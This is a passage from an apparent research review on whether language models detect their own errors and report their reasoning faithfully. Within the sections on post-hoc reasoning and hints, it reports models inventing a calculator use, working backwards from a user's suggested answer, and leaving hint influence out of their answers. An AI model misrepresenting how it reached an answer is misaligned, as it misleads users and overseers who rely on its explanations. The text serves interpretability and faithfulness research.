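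Huginn was 34% more accurate in cases where it switched answers than in cases where it didn't. Cui and Ye conclude that revising its answer makes the model more accurate, but they didn't prevent it from switching to see whether accuracy fell. The questions on which it switched may also have differed from the others. A better-controlled comparison used the same questions with different wrong options. The model's probabilities took 54% more rounds to settle when those options were plausible than when they were obviously unrelated. Huginn therefore does more processing before settling when the choice is harder, and none of this processing appears as text.

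## Whether models recognise and correct their own errors

Suppose a model writes "Three coats cost $32" when the right figure is $42. Its activations may differ from those after a correct step, which would be an internal signal of the error. It may also write that the step is wrong, or give the right total at the end. Each of these can happen without the others. A model can write "Wait" after a correct step, repeat the wrong figure despite an internal signal of the error, or redo the sum correctly without any sign that it detected the mistake.

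### The argument that errors must compound

Yann LeCun, for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, argues that models that write one token at a time can't stay accurate for long. The reasoning is the same as in Bachmann and Nagarajan's 200-token calculation. If each token has a probability e of being wrong, a text of n tokens is entirely correct with probability

P = (1 − e)ⁿ

*Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual example, in which a model with a 1% error rate per token produces a fully correct 100-token text only 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). In September 2025 LeCun still maintained that "Auto-Regressive LLMs are doomed", according to PPC Land's *lecun calls auto regressive llms doomed at nyu seminar*.

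The algebra in the error-compounding argument is right, but the argument assumes a constant error rate, independent errors and no corrections, as Miranda (2026) points out in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*. Sawtell-Rickson (2025) notes in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* that LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview.

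Dropping the last assumption changes the result completely. Miranda suggests a Markov chain with two states, on course and off course. If r is the chance per token of getting back on course, the chance of being on course after n tokens is

r/(e + r) + e/(e + r) × (1 − e − r)ⁿ

With e = 0.01 and r = 0.05, a value made up for illustration, this levels off at 83% within 100 tokens. The text may still contain mistakes, but it usually reaches a correct conclusion.

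The error rate also varies between tokens. Arbuzov and colleagues cite a finding that only about 9% of tokens in ordinary text depend much on distant context. If only those tokens could be wrong, each with a 1% chance of error, a 100-token text would have a 0.99⁹ ≈ 91% chance of being entirely correct. They haven't fitted this model to data, so it is only an argument about how accuracy changes with length.

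Errors can also make later errors more likely. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words with a number for each and had them keep a running total, one word per turn. Qwen3-32B was almost always right on the first turn, but within 15 turns more than half of its runs contained a mistake. The researchers then rewrote the models' earlier replies to contain a chosen share of errors. Models shown more errors were less accurate at turn 100, even though a turn counted as correct if the model added the new number properly to the previous total, whether or not that total was right. Larger models had the same problem but reasoning models did not, so whether errors compound depends partly on training.

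### The value axis

If a model is to get back on course by itself, something in the network has to respond to being off course. Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, looked for such a signal in Qwen3-8B:

1. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 300 conversations in which an assistant has to rewrite paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as "include a dash". The only feedback is +1 or −1.
2. The researchers took the first paragraph that the assistant wrote after discovering the rule, and recorded Qwen's activations before and after the dash.
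3. They subtracted the average "before" activation from the average "after" activation.

The resulting direction is the value axis. With rules that the researchers had held back, it separated the text before and after success with an AUROC above 0.95. (AUROC is the chance that a random example of one kind scores higher than a random example of the other. Guessing gives 0.5.)

The axis also worked on other tasks. When the researchers asked Qwen whether its answer to a competition maths problem was correct, its value on the axis just before it replied separated confident from unconfident replies with an AUROC above 0.75. While Qwen was working through a problem, this value fell sharply just before it backtracked.

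In ten attempts at each of 425 maths problems, steering Qwen by adding the axis direction made backtracking less common, and subtracting it made backtracking more common. On programming problems, adding it produced shorter solutions with fewer comments. So Qwen has an internal signal that affects whether it writes down doubts, similar to the confidence direction Cheng and colleagues found.

It is less clear whether the signal tracks actual mistakes. On 225 programming problems, shuffling the lines of a correct solution lowered the value by about 1.05 standard deviations. Replacing the variable names with single letters, which doesn't make a program wrong, still lowered it by 0.69. Real bugs and syntax errors were harder to separate from correct code.

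Training can also shift the signal for irrelevant reasons. Jiang and colleagues trained 50 copies of the model to prefer an arbitrary word, such as "grapefruit", to several others. The preferred word then had the highest value 36.2% of the time, up from 21%. When the researchers told some of these copies to use their preferred words in the names of functions and variables, the copies wrote fewer comments, as if someone had steered them towards confidence. The axis therefore seems to measure confidence more than correctness.

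### Recovering from an inserted error

In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) inserted arithmetic errors such as "3 + 4 = 6" into the written reasoning of four models. They compared the conclusion of the reasoning with the final answer. In one case, a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek R1 model carried the error through its reasoning to a total of $20, but then gave the correct answer, $18.

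On school maths problems, the three R1 models gave a right answer after wrong reasoning in 55% to 78% of cases, and corrected the error within the reasoning in fewer than 6%. By contrast, Qwen3-4B corrected the error within the reasoning in 42.7% of cases and only in the final answer in 20.1%.

The pattern also appeared on new problems that the researchers had written, so memorized answers are unlikely to explain it. It appeared even when the researchers hid the question, so the models probably weren't ignoring the reasoning and solving the problem again from the question. But the reasoning usually repeats the numbers in the problem, so a model could still recalculate 3 + 4 while writing its answer and get 7, even if nothing in the network had identified the 6 as a mistake.

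Phan and colleagues looked for such a signal by comparing activations during correct answers that followed corrupted reasoning with those during correct answers that followed sound reasoning. They call the average difference the critique vector. In Qwen3-4B, the words it promotes most include "wrongly" and "Nope". Adding the vector made the models better at identifying mistakes, and subtracting it made them worse. When the researchers extended the models' reasoning, adding the vector also led to more correct solutions. These results are better evidence than the recoveries that the models have a signal they can use, though the vector may partly represent the presence of an error in the text rather than a process for fixing it.

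The models rarely recovered from their own errors. On the original school problems, a right answer followed wrong reasoning in at most 1.9% of all runs. Most of the reasoning was correct, so a fairer measure is the share of wrong reasoning that led to a right answer. The 8-billion-parameter R1 model reasoned wrongly in 17.5% of runs and still reached the right answer in 1.9%, so its share was about 11%. The other models' shares were lower. An inserted error such as "3 + 4 = 6" is easy to correct because the model would hardly ever make it. A model's own mistakes tend to occur where its knowledge or method is weak, and the same weakness can affect its checking.

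### Signals that don't change the reply

The Jacobian lens, which turns a model's activations into lists of words, sometimes shows the model reacting to a problem before it has written anything. In one example from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the lens showed Claude Sonnet 4.5 detecting a bug in code it was reading. The researchers didn't intervene on that signal, so the example doesn't show what effect the signal has.

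The researchers studied another case more systematically by asking Sonnet 4.5 to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as better animal welfare and lower food costs. They then wrote the start of its reply for it, selecting the option it had rejected. Just after "Option A" or "Option B", the word "BUT" became prominent in the lens, much more than when they selected the preferred option or inserted a factual error.

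In 88% of cases, Claude still argued for the option it had rejected. In 11% it ended the reply, and in the one remaining case it wrote that it had no preferences. When the inserted text was a factual error, such as the wrong capital city, Claude corrected the error or ended the reply almost every time. The lens showed signs of conflict there too, including the word "false". An internal signal of conflict can therefore come before a correction or have no visible effect, and training may determine which happens.

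A model can also correct an error without mentioning it. In a safety test of Claude Opus 4.6, a software tool returned a wrong value and the model replaced it with the right one. The lens showed "secret" immediately after the wrong value appeared.

### Confidence that doesn't fall

If a model has a usable signal of its own errors, its stated confidence should fall when it makes one. Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens*, tested this on four non-reasoning models with 7 to 15 billion parameters. After each step of a maths solution, the model had to state, as percentages, its confidence in that step and its confidence that the whole solution was on track. Claude Opus 5.5 located the first mistake in each of 2,017 flawed solutions.

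At the first mistake in a solution, the models' average confidence was still between 95% and 99.9%. Confidence dropped by ten points or more at 8.7% of Llama's mistakes and at no more than 1.6% of any other model's. Among steps at the same point in a solution, confidence distinguished wrong steps from right ones with an AUROC of 0.50 to 0.56, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

Theron then cut the solutions off after the first mistake, replaced both percentages with 95% or 10%, and had the models continue. He did the same after correct steps. The table shows how often the final answer was right.

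| Model | Mistake, marked 95% | Mistake, marked 10% | Correct step, marked 95% | Correct step, marked 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 21.2% | 27.5% | 92.6% | 89.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.6% | 20.8% | 81.8% | 68.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 4.7% | 8.4% | 69.7% | 62.1% |
| Phi-4 | 2.0% | 24.5% | 93.8% | 75.7% |

The models can thus repair some mistakes that they don't report, once a low number in the text prompts them to reconsider. But the same number also makes them abandon correct work. Theron calculates how often a warning has to be right to do more good than harm:

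break-even = loss on correct steps / (gain on mistakes + loss on correct steps)

For Llama, this is 13.0 / (10.2 + 13.0), or 56%. For Qwen it is about 36%.

The written percentages may not reflect everything in the activations. A model could have an internal signal, like Qwen3-8B's value axis, and still write "95%" because it usually does. Theron's result is therefore evidence against using written confidence to detect errors, but it doesn't rule out an internal signal of them.

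Reasoning models express doubt much more often than ordinary models. In *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) counted maths solutions that took a wrong path, corrected it and reached the right answer. In ordinary models, these made up less than 1% of solutions, and the correction nearly always followed a visible contradiction or failed check. In four reasoning models, 22% to 35% of the corrections came without any visible error.

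On average, only 24% of those unprompted doubts occurred when the solution was wrong. Kim and colleagues argue that the doubts are still worthwhile because many wrong solutions never produce a visible contradiction. When they inserted a short doubt such as "Wait, is that correct?" into failed solutions from two ordinary models, about 15% of those solutions then reached the right answer.

They also argue that uncertainty can't affect later text until the model writes it down. However, the model uses more than the written words to choose later tokens, because the key-value cache holds the results of earlier processing. A written doubt may have a larger or more reliable effect, but the steering experiments on the value axis suggest that an unwritten signal has some effect too.

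### The user's error and the model's own

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separated knowing the right answer from using that knowledge to correct an error. He put the same mistake, such as "The answer is 3" for 1 + 1, either in the user's message or at the start of the model's reply. Apart from the role markers, the text was identical. He then calculated

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the reply / accuracy with the error in the user's message)

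If a model recovers from 80 of 100 errors in the user's text but only 28 of the same errors in its own, its blind spot is 1 − 28/80 = 65%. The average blind spot was 64.5% for 14 models without reasoning training, and Claude Sonnet 4's was 41.4%. These models therefore had the knowledge to correct many of the errors they left in their replies.

*Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) tries to explain the blind spot by asking why generating a token suppresses a model's ability to detect an error in it. But in Tsui's main test, the models hadn't generated the errors, so the cause must be the role marker or the position in the conversation. Tsui found more evidence for this by steering. He took the average difference between activations for errors in the reply and errors in the user's message, and subtracted it at the last token of an error in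 the reply. Two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters generally corrected more errors as he increased the steering strength, up to a point. Steering in random directions mostly had little effect.

Training seems to be the main reason for the blind spot. A typical example in ordinary instruction data contains no words like "Wait" or "However" that could introduce a correction, while typical examples in two reasoning datasets contain 30 and 170. Training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 5,306 reasoning examples reduced its blind spot by 76%. Reasoning models had a small blind spot or none. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on school maths, reasoning training reduced the blind spot from 69% to −3%, meaning the model did slightly better with errors in its own text than in the user's.

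Adding "Wait" after the error worked almost as well. It raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy with reasoning turned off from 4.5% to 79.3%, compared with 89.4% with reasoning turned on. But every item in these tests contained an error, so "Wait" could not turn a correct answer into a wrong one, as doubt sometimes did in Theron's experiment.

The 64.5% figure is for inserted errors, so it doesn't estimate how often models fail to correct their own mistakes. When Tsui presented errors that models had made and left uncorrected as the user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. He treats this as a lower limit on the share they could have caught. The models may have lacked the knowledge to recognise the rest.

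### Asking for a second look

In 2023, Huang and colleagues found that models often failed to improve their reasoning when asked to review it without help. Some earlier successes had depended on telling the model when its answer was wrong. Later papers still cite the 2023 result, and *AhaPro* (2026) adds that an unaided review may lead a model to change a correct answer.

More recent models do better, though unevenly. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) had five models answer questions and then reconsider their answers with no new information. One test asked for true-or-false values that satisfy a list of logical conditions, which are hard to find but easy to check. The other tests below are BIG-Bench Extra Hard (BBEH), a set of reasoning tasks, and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of expert-level questions. All figures are percentages of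 questions.

| Model and test | Right at first | Right after review | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, logic | 75.6 | 93.6 | 17.9 | 0.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, BBEH multiple choice | 35.0 | 34.5 | 12.8 | 13.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, logic | 97.0 | 100 | 3.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, BBEH multiple choice | 84.0 | 85.1 | 4.0 | 2.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, HLE | 34.2 | 35.4 | 10.6 | 9.3 |

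On the logic test, neither model changed any correct answers to wrong ones. Simply answering again would have spoiled some, so the models must have distinguished right answers from wrong ones when reviewing them. On BBEH, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 38% of its right answers to wrong ones and fixed only 20% of its wrong ones, which looks much more like answering again than finding mistakes. Review helped more on BBEH tasks where answers were easier to check.

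Gemini gained little, partly because it had few errors left to fix and partly, Stav and colleagues suggest, because it may already correct itself while reasoning. In a word game with no single right answer, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its clue in about 99% of turns, and its score fell. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) found that in small models, longer self-correction went with lower accuracy. None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026.

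### Why a failing test helps

Suppose a model writes a program to add up the cost of three $14 coats and an $8 pair of boots. The program returns 40, so it fails a test that expects 50. The test result, which comes from running the program rather than from the model's prediction of what it does, is then added to the context. A model that only rereads its work uses the same weights and much the same context that produced the mistake, so it can easily repeat it.

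The test also keeps the model from replacing correct answers with wrong ones. In the earlier example, the model got 60 of 100 questions right, then retried all of them, fixing 24 answers and spoiling 24. If a reliable test limits the retries to the 40 wrong answers, the model still fixes 24 but spoils none, and its score rises to 84.

Detecting an error appears to be harder for models than repairing it. Theron cites a survey that reached this conclusion. He also cites an experiment by Tyen and colleagues, in which models that couldn't locate their own reasoning errors could correct them once told the exact step. In his own experiment, a sentence identifying the faulty step worked better than a 10% confidence mark for all four models, raising the share of right answers to between 13% and 43%. A failing test often gives similar information, such as the line where a program crashed.

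Outside checks also weaken the compounding-error argument. If a task has ten steps and a model gets each one right 90% of the time, it completes all ten correctly about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). Now suppose a program checks each step and allows up to three attempts. If the attempts are independent, each step succeeds with probability 1 − 0.1³ = 0.999, and the whole task succeeds about 99% of the time. Miranda gives the example of Lean, a program that rejects invalid mathematical proofs.

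In practice, a model's repeated attempts aren't independent, because a model that lacks a fact will probably fail the same way each time. Checkers also make mistakes. *AhaPro* cites research in which programs that guided a search through mathematical reasoning ranked candidates wrongly or discarded valid paths. A test covers only the cases its author included, so a program that passes with an order for three coats may still fail with an empty order.

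## Whether a model can say how it produced its text

When asked how it reached an answer, a model will usually give a fluent explanation. Unlike MYCIN, it has no record of its steps to consult. It generates the explanation like any other reply, from the text of the conversation, what it learned in training about how people explain things, and the cached results of earlier processing. Only the cached results come from the calculation that produced the answer.

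### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku calculates 36 + 59. Two groups of features work in parallel:

| Path | Features, in order | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate | Add something near 57; add something near 36 to something near 60 | The sum is near 92 |
| Last digit | Add something ending in 9; add a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 | The sum ends in 5 |

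The approximate path gives only a rough size, near 92, and the other path gives only the last digit, 5, which 85, 95 and 105 all share. Of the numbers that end in 5, 95 is closest to 92, so together the two paths favor "95".

The last-digit path works like a memorized table of one-digit sums, and Claude uses the same table in other kinds of text. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, Claude predicted the year 1995, which is 36 years after 1959. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 + 9 with one for 9 + 9, the prediction changed to 1998, so the feature affects the last digit, at least in that citation.

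The researchers also asked Claude for 36 + 59 in a conversation and then asked how it got the answer. Claude replied that it had added the ones to get 15, "carried the 1", and added the tens to get 9. The researchers traced the answer in this conversation and found the same two paths as before. Claude's explanation describes a correct way to add the numbers, but not the way they traced.

Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to how Claude learned each skill. It learned to explain addition from text in which people explain it, usually by describing carrying. It learned to add because training adjusted its weights to make the right answers more likely, and no text in the training data describes the resulting method. Training also never compared the explanation with the calculation, so a network that added in some other way could have learned to give the same explanation.

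### Reasoning built backwards from an answer

Claude explained its addition after it had answered, but steps written before an answer can help produce it. Lindsey and colleagues found one case in which the written steps did help and two in which they were misleading.

In the first case, Claude had to find the square root of 0.64. It wrote that it used the square root of 64, and the attribution graph showed that it did. The other two cases required the cosine of 23,423, which Claude can't calculate directly. In one of them, it wrote that it had used a calculator, although it had none. The graph showed no sign of a real calculation, but the method could have missed one.

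The other problem included multiplying the cosine by 5, and the user said they had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. Claude wrote that the cosine was 0.8 and then multiplied it by 5 to get 4. According to the graph, it had taken the 4 from the user's message and divided it by 5 to get 0.8. The cosine is about 0.755 if the angle is in radians. Suppressing the features for "4", "5" or "divide by 5" moved Claude away from 0.8. When the researchers changed the user's suggested answer, Claude's reasoning consistently ended at the new one. In the square root problem, changing the suggestion did not change the final answer.

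A model may also favor an answer before its reasoning starts, even when nobody has suggested one. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, trained probes on five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. The probes used activations from the last token before the reasoning to predict which of two answers the model would give. Their AUROC was above 0.99 on questions about whether a social interaction was acceptable, but 0.69 to 0.88 on logic problems. Written reasoning also helped most on logic, raising Gemma 2 9B's accuracy from 65.4% to 89.6%, so the models probably worked out more of the logic answers in the text.

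When Cox and colleagues steered the models towards the wrong answer, their reasoning often changed to support it. On one sports question, a steered model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. Other models stated true facts and then drew a conclusion that didn't follow. The researchers steered at every token of the reply, so these results don't show that the answer was fixed in advance.

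A more direct test is to replace the reasoning with three dots. In 18 of 20 combinations of model and task, this changed at most 20% of the answers. But when the researchers substituted misleading reasoning, all five models changed more than half of their answers on one task, spotting anachronisms. So a model that can reach an answer without written reasoning can still give a different one when the text contains misleading reasoning.

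### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

A common test of written reasoning uses hints:

1. A model answers a multiple-choice question.
2. It answers the question again with a hint that favors a different option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor prefers it.
3. If the model switches to that option, researchers check whether its reasoning acknowledges the hint.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that in a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so long reasoning is not a sign that a model is being open about its use of hints. Young tested 12 reasoning models with downloadable weights on 498 questions. Acknowledgment rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and depended more on the model family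 and training method than on size.

Much of a model's acknowledgment that a hint influenced it never reaches the final answer. The table shows results from *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, which examined 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint had influenced a model's answer. The 32.3% figure is the remainder after subtracting the other three percentages.

| Where the model acknowledged the hint | Share of cases |
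|---|---|
| Only in the reasoning | 55.4% |
| In both the reasoning and the answer | 32.3% |
| Only in the answer | 0.5% |
| In neither | 11.8% |

Someone who reads only the answer would therefore miss the hint in about two-thirds of the cases, according to *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026). Many users are in this position because chat products often hide or summarize the reasoning.

These percentages depend on what counts as acknowledgment. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. A model can also mention the professor's opinion without stating that it affected the answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues, conversely, that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. A short explanation always leaves something out, which is different from including a false step like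 the 0.8 in the cosine problem.

### Detecting an injected concept

To test whether a model can report on its activations, researchers need to know what those activations contain. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) therefore added a known concept, such as "bread", to Claude's activations. Lindsey told Claude that researchers could inject "thoughts" and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. A trial counted as a success only if Claude reported an injected thought before mentioning the word, and then named the right concept. If the word had come first, Claude could have inferred the concept from its own reply.

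Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and injection strength. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one. The injected vectors also didn't make it answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions. In one failed trial, Lindsey injected "ocean", and Claude denied detecting anything and added that the ocean "remains calm". Even when Claude succeeded, Lindsey could verify only that it had detected an injection and named the right concept, so its descriptions of how the thought felt may have been made up.

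Another of Lindsey's experiments tests something closer to the claim "I planned this". He asked Claude what word came to mind when it read a sentence, but wrote the reply himself, using an unrelated word such as "bread". When he then asked whether Claude had meant to say that, it usually replied that the word was an accident. If Lindsey had added the "bread" vector to Claude's activations on the sentence before the reply, Claude more often said the word was intentional. Adding the vector after the reply had no similar effect.

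The visible text was the same with and without the vector, so Claude's claims about its intentions depend partly on earlier activations. But Claude hadn't chosen the word in either case, and in the "bread" example it also made up a reason why the word had come to mind.

### Detecting something without knowing what

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the injection experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models. The table gives the rates at the best layer for each measure, counting only coherent replies:

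| Model | Reported an injection | Named the right concept | False reports without an injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 53.9% | 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 31.7% | 12.9% | 0 of 50 |

When Qwen named the wrong concept, it chose "apple" 74.8% of the time, whichever concept the researchers had injected. The researchers conclude that the models detect that something is unusual and then guess what it is. Injection also made Qwen more likely to agree with absurd statements. At one setting, it reported in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands, but it reported injected thoughts more often.

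*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traced how Gemma 3 27B detects an injected concept. By default, a group of "gate" features promotes the answer "No". An injection activates other features that suppress the gates, which makes "Yes" more likely. Naming the concept depends mostly on separate mechanisms in later layers. The base model, which had no further training, reported an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there was one. When the researchers removed a direction associated with refusing requests from the trained model, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false reports rose from 0% to 7.3%. Training may therefore have taught the model to deny internal states it could otherwise report.

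The prompt can have a similar effect. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) found signs of detection in the activations of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, even though the model's replies denied any injection. When the prompt included a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, the model's sensitivity to injections rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false reports rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

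The main objection is that a model could detect something unusual without monitoring its own activations. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) added trials in which they changed only the prompt, for example by telling the model that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B often reported these changes as injected thoughts. Even when the researchers offered "manipulated text" as a separate answer, the models couldn't reliably distinguish changed prompts from injected thoughts. Singh and colleagues point out that a simple rule could also detect injections, by printing "my activations were altered" whenever the activations are unusually large.

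*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) kept the text fixed, changed the activations at different positions, and asked the model which position had been altered. The study found internal components that affect both whether the model reports a change and which position it names. This makes a general tendency to answer "yes" a less likely explanation for the model's answers, but a detector of unusual activations could also find the altered position.

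All these experiments use artificial disturbances, and detecting those may not help a model describe its ordinary processing. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a more natural test, in which models judged whether sentences were grammatical. Each model's judgments matched its own probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

A model can also fail to report a state that is affecting it. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), researchers injected a representation of pain into a model. This changed the model's behavior, and the researchers could still detect the representation at the point where the model formed its answer. They could train the model to name the state without error. Without that training, it reported the state at most 2.2 percentage points more often than in matched control trials.

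### The part that a model can report

Some internal content is much easier for a model to report than the rest. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a test of this in which researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item, such as a sport, and then name it. The Jacobian lens showed "soccer" just before Claude wrote it. When the researchers replaced the representation of "soccer" with the one for "rugby", Claude named rugby.

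They then split the full representation of each concept into the part that the lens can express as words and everything else. The part covered by the lens made up only 6–7% of the representation's variance. They repeated the replacement with each part separately, at equal strength:

| What the researchers replaced | New item among the model's top five outputs |
|---|---|
| The part covered by the lens | 59% |
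| Everything else | 5% |

When researchers stopped the remaining part from affecting the part covered by the lens, the 5% fell to zero. So most of what the network represents about a concept has little direct effect on what it reports. According to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), the reportable part holds a few dozen concepts at a time and makes up less than a tenth of the activity across all of Claude's processing.

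This may help explain why a model could correctly name a word it had planned but wrongly describe how it did addition. The lens can show a planned rhyme, such as "fight", before the model writes it. But a model that can report a concept may not be able to report the steps that produced it.

### What "I planned this" is worth

A model's report is stronger evidence if the model rarely makes false ones. In Lindsey's injection experiment, Claude reported the injected concept about 20% of the time and made no false reports in 100 trials. Even if the true rate of false reports were 3%, a reader who initially thought an injection was 50% likely could be about 87% confident of one after a report (20 / 23). Without a report, the reader's estimate would fall only to about 45% (80 / 177), because Claude misses most injections.

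These experiments didn't measure how often a model says "I planned this" when it did plan and when it didn't. If a model claimed to have planned a rhyme in 90% of the cases where it had and 80% of those where it had improvised, the claim would raise a reader's estimate of the chance that it had planned from 50% to only 53%.

A model can also easily make such claims from the text alone. It can describe any rhyme as planned, and it can write "I caught my mistake" whenever a correct total follows a wrong one. A reader learns little from either claim beyond what is already in the text.

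MYCIN's trace is much stronger evidence because the program recorded each rule as it applied it. Testing a model's statement that it planned a rhyme requires an intervention like the one on "rabbit", which a user who sees only the chat cannot run.
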